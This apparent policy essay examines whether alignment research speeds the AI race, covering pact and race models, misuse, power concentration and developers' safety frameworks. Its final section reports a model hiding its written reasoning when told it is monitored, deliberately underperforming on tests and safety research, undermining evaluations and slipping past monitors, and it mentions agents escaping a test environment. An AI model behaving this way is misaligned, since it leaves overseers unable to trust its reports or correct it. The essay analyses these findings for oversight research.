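| Risk if a country rushes | Risk if both hold back | Smallest v at which a pact holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.89 |
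| 20% | 4% | 0.83 |

If both countries put v at 0.7, a pact that held before the research now breaks, and the risk doubles from 10% to 20%. The last row shows the case where the research also makes the slow path safer, which seems likely because the countries would have more time to use it. Even then, the pact breaks at 0.7, though at 0.85 it would survive and the risk would fall to 4%.

But the pact might have failed even without the research. If it had a probability q of holding, and failure meant a race with a 50% risk, the overall risk without the research was 10q + 50(1 − q) percent. Research that was certain to break the pact would still reduce the risk, to 20%, if q was below 75%. Today q is surely much lower than that, because the United States and China are so far from any agreement.

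As in the race models, a smaller advance is more likely to backfire. If research lowers the risk of rushing only to 40%, the pact holds only if v is above 0.67. If the pact breaks as a result, the research does harm whenever q was above 25%.

Whether leaders keep the pact depends on how risky they believe rushing is. If they wrongly think that alignment research has lowered the risk of rushing from 50% to 20%, they may break the pact and raise the actual risk from 10% to 50%. If they already believed the risk of rushing was 20% and research shows that it is really 50%, they have a new reason not to rush.

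Alignment research may also benefit only one developer. A developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has more reason to race, a problem that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the Saviour's Trap. Helping the careful developer win is not a reliable solution, since *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers may fail to promote safety if those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors. Sharing the alignment methods would remove this reason to race, but only if rivals used them.

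### Making recklessness less deadly or safety research faster

Whether alignment research encourages racing may depend on what the research improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to 1 while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. The threshold is much like the top of Carlsmith's safety range. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may occur and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

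In the simplest version, a disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. Both firms can settle on pacing (staying at the threshold) if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and on racing if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, pacing is stable when λ is at least 0.5 and racing is stable when λ is at most 1, so either could happen when λ is 0.9. If alignment research makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold and λ falls to 0.4, only racing is stable. If research instead raises the threshold faster, so that g is 0.6, these limits drop to 0.4 and 0.8. With λ still at 0.9, only pacing is stable, because firms that stay within the threshold now give up less speed.

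This result is encouraging for people who work on alignment. Developers give up less by being patient when a method lets them build more capable systems safely. But a method that only makes reckless development less likely to end in disaster makes recklessness more attractive. Much real research probably does both. The result also assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. If firms hide new models for a while before deploying them, pacing becomes harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger.

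### What people and companies actually do

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race game. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If players compensated for risk, they should have been more reckless at 60% than at 90%, but the planned comparison found no difference. From the second round on, the 10% group was not significantly more reckless either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

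This suggests that rivalry matters more than the level of danger. If so, better alignment might not change developers' speed much. But the analysis of rivalry was exploratory, and a setback that affects only one player in a game is very different from a catastrophe that also kills a developer's rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also attributes much of the speed to rivalry. In Gan's main example, three companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. Under a common rule that best served the companies' joint interests, it would take 69 months. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between the two cases, and most of the rest comes from companies ignoring the danger they create for one another. But Gan assumes the racing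 speed and then fits the strength of the contest to it, so these figures do not measure the real race.

The clearest evidence that safety affects speed comes from release decisions. A broad biology classifier let Anthropic launch Fable 5 sooner, and OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was poorly aligned.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that confidence in safety must limit how fast developers scale up AI, and he expects monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck. If so, better monitoring would speed up development. Such deliberate risk compensation isn't necessarily harmful. In Carlsmith's terms, it lets the capability frontier rise when the safety range does. The danger is that developers overestimate how much safety has improved, or that competition pushes them further than the improvement justifies.

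Pachocki wrote that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, even though he described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the model came out only days before his essay. OpenAI's research was still speeding up. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August.

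None of this shows that a company has started training a model sooner because alignment had improved. OpenAI's staff spent much more time on safety after the Hugging Face incident, so the company responds to bad news. It is reasonable to infer that good news would have the opposite effect, but to confirm this, outsiders would need to see how companies make these decisions.

### Does safety research give companies cover?

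Some campaigners think that safety researchers at AI companies help speed up the AI race, whatever their intentions. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes this case in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She argues that nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic. She also compares AI development to a speeding train without brakes, and says people should stop it before deciding where to go.

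One complaint is that alignment makes products easier to sell. This is well documented for RLHF, which Pachocki also calls key to training early AI assistants. A separate complaint is that safety teams make companies look responsible, so governments, customers and employees tolerate a race they would otherwise oppose. This is much harder to establish, because it depends on what those people would have done without the safety teams.

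The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may be an example. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, soon after company leaders had called for slower progress. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, such audits do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Even forcing every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. Under a common speed limit, the risk is 4%.

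The accord could give companies credit for safety without making them slow down. But it probably did not replace a limit on the speed of AI development, since the Trump administration opposed a slowdown anyway.

The main reply is that safety work also produces evidence for slowing development. Pachocki argues for a slowdown partly because OpenAI's own tests showed that monitoring models' written reasoning was becoming less reliable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the push for government action to a series of disclosures by the companies. In April, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which began when its agents escaped a test environment. Later that month, Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head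 of AI safety and alignment, signed the letter on pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

The order of events does not prove that the disclosures caused the letter, and the July incident was a security failure, not a research finding. Still, outsiders could hardly have run OpenAI's tests on its internal models. The charge that alignment research helps companies justify faster development is most convincing against work that improves a model's usual behaviour without making hidden failures easier to find, because such work can raise confidence in the model more than it improves safety. Testing and monitoring are least open to this charge, as long as companies publish bad results as well as good ones.

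Researchers can also influence how rivals respond by choosing what to share. Stafford and colleagues suggest sometimes withholding a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the danger substantially, or concentrating on making less powerful versions of a technology safer so that states choose those instead. This makes sense if rivals are holding back because they fear the most powerful version. The leading AI developers are hardly holding back, so withholding alignment methods from them now would mostly make the existing race more dangerous. The advice would become much more relevant if governments agreed on a pact and a modest safety advance could tempt one of them to leave it.

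## Misuse and concentrated power, which alignment may not reduce

In the race models, disaster happens when an AI system goes wrong. But the winning developer's system could do exactly what its owner wants and still cause a catastrophe if the owner wants something terrible. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, regards this as the more basic danger. On this view, artificial superintelligence (ASI) is dangerous because of the power it gives people, whether or not any system goes rogue, and much alignment work brings that power closer. Nielsen adds that some people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible.

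If so, alignment may lower one kind of catastrophic risk while raising another, and its overall value depends on which dangers are largest.

### Trading one catastrophe for another

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this possibility as a dilemma. They are the philosophers who argued against racing to AGI, and here they have in mind AGI that pursues goals and is much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

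1. Such a system would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. If it is misaligned, it will probably try to, because power is useful for almost any goal.
3. If it is aligned, it will do what the people it is aligned to want.
4. Some of those people may want to dominate or harm everyone else.
5. So AGI could cause a catastrophe whether or not developers succeed in aligning it.

The second step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire power and resources. Critics reply that a takeover would also have drawbacks for the system, which may have better ways of reaching its goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a sufficiently superior system could take over easily, and that it could seek power while also using a better method. Another objection is that AGI may act on habits learned in training and not pursue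 any goal consistently, but training could also reward power-seeking habits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this half of the dilemma credible but not established, and concede that a system with limited goals might be less inclined to seek extreme power.

The third and fourth steps come from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued that completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. A small group with a near-monopoly on it would have more power than any existing technology provides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the definition alone does not establish this. The people in danger from a system aligned to some group are those outside the group, and nobody is outside a group that includes everyone whose interests matter morally. That answers Friederich in principle, but people's interests conflict, so somebody still has to decide how the system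 weighs them.

Alignment also comes in degrees, and it can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals at one time, while a dynamically aligned one continues to share them as they change. A dictator could use a dynamically aligned system for a long, complicated plan, whereas a statically aligned one might stop cooperating when the plan changed. But a statically aligned system could also drift into misalignment, which brings back the risk of an AI takeover.

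Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the dilemma can be escaped. Whether alignment raises the risk of misuse is an empirical question about particular techniques and the people who use them.

### What the techniques make possible

A model without any alignment training is unpredictable and hard to direct, so it would not be much help in an elaborate crime. Training it to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to everyone, including criminals. Developers also train models to be harmless, which makes them less useful to criminals, but users can often get around this training or undo it.

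Alignment techniques work for almost any purpose. Researchers can make a model more honest by changing its internal activity, and they can use the same method to make it less honest. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback that another model bases on written principles. When Anthropic's researchers introduced it, they warned that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) give examples from practice in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can also shape a model's answers. Elon Musk publicly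 promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and its tone soon changed.

Censorship is much less severe than the catastrophes in the dilemma, but these cases show that whoever controls a model's training can use both alignment techniques and capability limits for their own ends. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data, much as other developers filter out virology. Ball and Hackemann note that filtering is the most demanding of these methods but changes a model most deeply. They still want alignment research to continue, because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm.

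Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similar position. They think some influential alignment techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. They say the techniques may still be worth using. Suppose, hypothetically, that alignment lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If the two never happen together, the total risk falls by 7 percentage points, from 22% to 15%. If capability limits kept the risk of misuse at 2%, alignment would lower the total risk by 15 points, so alignment and limits are complements in this example.

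Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely could conclude that the same techniques are harmful on balance. If alignment lowers the chance of a takeover only from 3% to 1%, and misuse still rises from 2% to 10%, the total risk rises from 5% to 11%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, could ease the trade-off. It could prevent jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer the model. But robustness does not help if the people who train the model deliberately train it to behave badly, and a robust system with bad goals could be harder to correct.

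They are more optimistic about governance. Reducing competition, requiring outside risk assessments and checking who buys access to large amounts of computing power should each lower the risk of misuse or takeover without raising the other. Decisions about openness are more difficult, because publishing a model's parameters helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise powerful AI, but also gives malicious users the same access as the developer.

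### Aligned to whom?

Whether alignment reduces misuse depends heavily on whose goals the system is aligned with. Two hypothetical users of a very capable system illustrate the differences, one trying to make a biological weapon and the other a national leader planning a coup.

A system aligned only to its user would give the weapon maker expert help and the leader a loyal staff. The loyal staff may be the greater change, because a coup normally depends on soldiers and officials, many of whom may refuse to take part. If AI systems can do these people's work and always obey, the leader needs far fewer accomplices.

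Alignment to the developer gives better protection against the weapon maker, since most developers would want their system to refuse, and removing hazardous knowledge can add to this protection. Whether it protects against the leader depends on who can control the developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a government might coerce a company's staff into retraining a system to serve the government's purposes. The more faithfully the system follows its developer, the more the leader gains from this coercion. Filtering out virology would hardly hinder a coup, which requires planning, surveillance and persuasion, and much of this is also useful for ordinary work.

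A system aligned to broader values should refuse both people, but someone has to define those values. Chinese law already requires AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", which officials could describe as alignment to society.

It is also hard to combine broader values with human control. To stop the leader, the system would have to resist being retrained. But safety researchers usually want a system that lets people correct it, because its first goals may be wrong and a system that resists correction may be impossible to fix. The danger is that a leader can redirect a correctable system towards a coup. Developers could try to prevent this by requiring several independent people or institutions to approve any important change to a system's goals. The leader would then need approval from all of them, though a government that controls the courts and the companies might get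 it.

Even researchers who agree about whom a system should serve may disagree about which failures matter. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes between doing tasks reliably, avoiding harm to society and avoiding an AI takeover. Training a model to make up fewer facts makes it more reliable and reduces misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it also makes a misaligned system more competent. A claim that a technique "improves alignment" therefore doesn't show which risks it reduces.

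### Casper's case against aligning superintelligence

Stephen Casper, who helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on data filtering, goes further than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. In a June 2026 interview with Shapira, Casper supported a pause in AI development but also wanted to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He puts the chance of doom at 5–10% and is relatively unworried about rogue AI. He mainly worries that a few companies with extremely powerful AI could leave the public enfeebled. He does not oppose all safety research, and he continues to work on safeguards for open-weight models.

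In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the people controlling AI are reliably benevolent and AI's effects on society as a whole don't cause a catastrophe. Neither condition is likely to last. Transformative technologies have historically spread, and some of the people who get powerful AI will be malicious or reckless. Better alignment could speed up AI development and make their misuse more harmful. Casper also argues that AI companies' preferred solution is convenient for them because it would give them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

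He compares this to nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, so the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" is virtually solved. But people are still in danger of nuclear war because of their institutions.

This is a good argument against the view that alignment is sufficient, but it doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary, because a bomb has no goals and cannot decide to launch itself. If it could, preventing that would be urgent even though governments might also launch it deliberately.

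A commenter on Casper's essay makes this reply in more detail, arguing that if nobody solves alignment, more and more people will get access to a profitable method of building powerful systems whose goals don't include human survival. The commenter compares alignment to the strictest laboratory precautions for handling dangerous viruses. Better precautions are worth inventing even though some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses with weaker ones. In the commenter's view, some people should develop the precautions while others persuade laboratories to use them and argue against the riskiest research.

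Casper answered that he was not against alignment solutions, but thought companies gave them more attention than their usefulness deserved. He also thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. That view looks harder to defend after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment failures. A system that outperforms its supervisors would presumably be even harder to align.

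Casper's two proposals would work best together if a pause were certain to hold. If it failed, people would face a superintelligence without the research on aligning it. Judging by the invented numbers, this gamble might still make sense only if the risk of takeover were low and limits and governance did little to contain misuse. Someone who shares his worries about misuse but thinks takeover is more likely has good reason to support both a pause and alignment research.

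### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control over their future without a malicious leader or a rebellious AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, both sources of influence weaken.

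In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most people can buy what they want because they can earn money by doing something useful. If AI does most of that work and governments don't redistribute the profits, people lose both their wages and their influence over what companies produce. States could change in a similar way, because a government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on their labour.

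People can lose influence this way even if nobody wants them to. Suppose every company has AI systems that do exactly what its managers ask. A company that insists on human review of every important decision may be slower than its competitors and lose business to them. Others then give their systems more authority to avoid losing business too. The process can also start before AI can do a job, because people have less reason to train for work they expect it to take over.

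Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain wealthy, perhaps through government payments, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In a more severe one, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

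Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence both politics and public opinion, which could make it harder for people to notice the problem and use the government to protect themselves. Highly capable, aligned systems might instead help people coordinate. A commenter on Casper's essay expects systems much smarter than people to solve most coordination problems. That could work if people can still choose what the systems are for, but it is less reassuring if the systems serve companies that benefit from the lack of coordination.

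Alignment should at least affect how the process ends. As long as powerful systems obey their owners, the owners keep their power, so the result might be closer to rule by a few people than to the disempowerment of everyone. Owners could still lose their influence if the systems act too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee, which Kulveit and colleagues expect. The argument that most people could lose influence therefore seems stronger than the argument that everyone would.

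*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption behind these scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption through enormous social disruption. Unrest or economic collapse might interrupt AI progress, which could slow the loss of human influence, but relying on that would be a poor plan. Capability restraint would interrupt progress deliberately and with less damage. It would limit how many jobs AI could take over and give governments time to adapt. But a ban on training new models would not stop companies from using existing ones to replace workers, so it would have to be combined with other policies.

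### How restraint could concentrate power

Restraint can also concentrate power. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries about it, though it applies to some forms of restraint more than others. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over others. A national regulator can stop a dangerous project without owning any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes without building them.

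International restraint is harder because there is no neutral regulator. If an American company wanted permission to build a more capable system, international inspectors might need to see its most sensitive algorithms, and the US government would worry that some inspectors would pass them to China. Countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything in a single project, or one country could become strong enough to impose rules on the rest. Either solution would concentrate power. Carlsmith describes a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Such a coalition could enforce safety rules, but nobody outside it would have much protection if it abused its position.

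Proposals for restraint differ greatly in how much they would concentrate power. Forethought's international project would have a monopoly on the most dangerous kinds of training, so whoever controlled the project could gain enormous power. MIRI's draft treaty would ban that training for everyone. It would give the United States and China special authority over inspections, but would not give either of them a superintelligence.

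Carlsmith offers several replies to the worry. Unrestrained development may also concentrate power in whichever company or government gets ahead. A pause gives people time to work out how to use AI while preserving checks and balances. Countries that don't worry about alignment might join one to prevent a rival from gaining military supremacy. Agreements can also divide oversight between independent bodies, require transparency and expire unless members renew them. A drawback of expiry dates is that everyone knows when the race may resume.

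Distributing AI widely has its own dangers, because it is harder to monitor who uses it and for what. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that neither concentration nor wide distribution is automatically safe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how it becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. The coup example does this by describing how AI could replace the people whose refusal would normally stop a leader.

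Restraint may also benefit countries that ignore it. Democracies might regulate their companies while authoritarian states continue developing AI, or an international pause might give those states time to catch up. In the worst case, one of them could achieve permanent military and economic dominance. An agreement that froze every country in its current position would avoid this if it worked.

Some people reply that extinction would be far worse than authoritarian rule, or that nobody could control a superintelligence anyway. Carlsmith doubts that either reply makes it safe to ignore the danger. The second reply weakens as alignment improves, because it matters more which country builds a superintelligence first if that country can control it. The winner can then impose its will, and a pause that lets the wrong country win could be disastrous. So progress on alignment can make badly designed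 restraint more dangerous, even while it makes AI less likely to escape human control.

A pause also leaves existing models in place, so criminals can keep using copies of open-weight models and may find better ways to extract dangerous help from them. The pause would still prevent them from getting more capable models for a while, and could give researchers time to develop vaccines or repair software. The danger would fall if defences improved faster than attackers' methods.

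*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* defends restraint on much broader grounds. It argues that even if researchers solved alignment, people would still face misuse, AI-assisted coups, gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment and other problems. Leaving even one of them unsolved could be catastrophic, so solving them individually is less promising than it looks. A worldwide moratorium on superintelligence gives people more time to work on all of them, which is an advantage over alignment research. But the time only helps if people use it that way, and some ways of enforcing a moratorium would make coups and concentrated power more likely. Carlsmith warns people who support restraint because of alignment not to assume that it helps equally with other risks.

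### Which measures help against which dangers

The table compares the likely effects of each measure when used alone. Limits can concentrate power further if only a government or a few companies may use the unrestricted version of a model.

| Danger | Alignment | Capability limits | Capability restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Helps, if it still works on systems more capable than their supervisors | Help somewhat, mainly through monitoring and restricted access | Helps, if it lasts and researchers use the time |
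| Misuse | Helps if the system refuses harmful requests; may harm if it serves any user | Help, especially when the model stays on its developer's servers | Helps by delaying new abilities; does nothing to remove existing ones |
| Concentrated power | May harm if the system obeys whoever controls it; helps if it refuses to assist a coup and resists retraining | Do almost nothing against people who control the developer; may harm if only they have full access | Helps if it preserves checks and balances; may harm if it centralises development or favours countries that ignore it |
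| Gradual disempowerment | Does little while competition rewards replacing people | Do little, because the abilities that replace workers are the ones companies sell | Helps by giving society time to adapt; does nothing to stop the spread of existing models |

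## Rules that let development continue only with evidence of safety

A government or company could tie restraint to alignment by adopting a rule that developers may build or release a more capable system only after showing that it is safe. Restraint would last as long as alignment was inadequate and ease as alignment improved. In Carlsmith's terms, the capability frontier could advance only as the safety range expanded.

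Such a rule would deliberately end the separation between alignment research and capability control in decision-making. It would also give companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment research, because they could not sell the next model without it. But nobody can observe the safety range directly, so people have to estimate it from tests and arguments. If they overestimate it, they will approve a dangerous system believing it is safe.

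### Arguments that a system cannot or will not cause a catastrophe

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and described four arguments a developer could make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the measures around the system would stop it from causing one, that people can trust it not to try, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

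The easiest argument to make is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The developer lists the ways the system could cause one, works out which abilities each would require, and tests for them. If the system fails the tests even when testers try hard to bring the abilities out, the developer can make this argument without knowing anything about the system's goals.

This argument no longer works once models start passing the tests. Anthropic (2026) reported, when announcing version 3.0 of its safety policy, that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

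Much the same happened with AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating that work, but found that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. So it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. The argument for safety then depends on what the model would do and whether anyone would catch it, rather than on what it can do.

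Capability limits can let developers use the inability argument for longer. A developer that has filtered virology out of a model's training data can keep arguing that the model is little help with a pandemic virus, even as it improves at everything else. But companies want their models to plan and program well, so to show that loss of control is unlikely, they will have to rely increasingly on monitoring and evidence of alignment.

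### What Anthropic changed about stopping

Anthropic used to have something close to an approval rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment applied regardless of what Anthropic's competitors did.

Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each dangerous level of capability, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could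 no longer do research on the most capable models.

Anthropic's remaining promise to stop depends on its rivals and applies to "highly capable" models. Models meet Anthropic's definition if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

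Anthropic considers three situations:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
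- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy without greater expense, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation in which a promise to stop would be hardest to keep. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the present in roughly those terms. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

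The case for the change is reasonable. A company that stops alone may achieve little, and no single company may be able to put in place some of the safeguards the old policy called for. As Anthropic notes, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting a model's parameters "currently not possible". Anthropic could have nominally kept its old promise by defining the next level of safeguards loosely, but it admitted the problem instead. Still, the company rewrote its rule before reaching the levels at which the rule would have been hardest to follow, and this is likely to happen again with voluntary rules.

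The new policy puts more weight on disclosure. Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve. Anthropic must show the report to outside reviewers if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot stop a model.

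### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

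Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, comes closest to using safety cases by name. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. An earlier version, from February 2025, said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

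| Company | What it requires of itself at a dangerous level | How rivals affect this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A published assessment of the risks and of why the benefits justify them | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are careful too |
| OpenAI | Adequate safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | It may relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
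| Google DeepMind | A safety case review before release and before some internal uses | It has said that its adoption may depend on theirs |

Each company has made its caution depend partly on its rivals' caution. This resembles the stag hunt between countries, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Such conditions could help companies restrain one another if each could see what the others were doing, but otherwise they mostly give each company a reason to continue development.

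Anthropic credits these voluntary policies with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union, which have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Requiring a developer to publish a framework is much weaker than requiring it to get permission, because the developer can still write the standard and judge whether it has met it.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to apply its own framework to inconclusive evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* on 7 August that the company was pausing some work because it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model has critical cyber abilities.

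OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned run was to stay on hold longer, until smaller runs had provided "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

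The condition on the largest run is a small approval rule. OpenAI delayed a bigger step while it collected evidence from smaller ones. The two-week pause was mainly about security, and OpenAI could end it by finishing a list of repairs. Deciding when there is enough evidence of alignment is much harder, and OpenAI had to make that decision itself.

It was also somewhat unclear who inside the company would make these judgments. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now report to its head of safety.

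OpenAI had earlier been unable to rule out the Critical level, and by November it had decided that two of its models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had reached it. It released both with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, as Mowshowitz recounts. This is consistent with a framework that asks for adequate safeguards at the Critical level, but it means that OpenAI released models at the most serious level based on its own judgement of its safeguards.

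### What the tests of Astra could not settle

That judgement is difficult because the models have become harder to test. Developers watch a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure how well GPT-6 Astra could control this reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, on reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter what it wrote in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

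Astra sometimes wrote down much less of its reasoning when OpenAI's researchers told it that someone was monitoring that reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools. OpenAI also found cases in which Astra deliberately did worse on a test, or reasoned about how people were evaluating it and acted to undermine the evaluation. These findings are OpenAI's own, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested a different behavior, whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment.

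Another result was more reassuring. In a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. This is hard to combine with the other findings, because a model can produce fewer warnings either by behaving better or by hiding bad behaviour better. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's monitors also failed to flag most of the sessions in which Astra quietly underperformed on safety research.

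Google DeepMind anticipated part of this problem. In its framework, it suggests automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first defence against deceptive models, but accepts that monitoring will not be enough once a model can reason effectively without writing its reasoning down. Developers will then need another defence, and research on the alternatives is unfinished. OpenAI has started using classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token.

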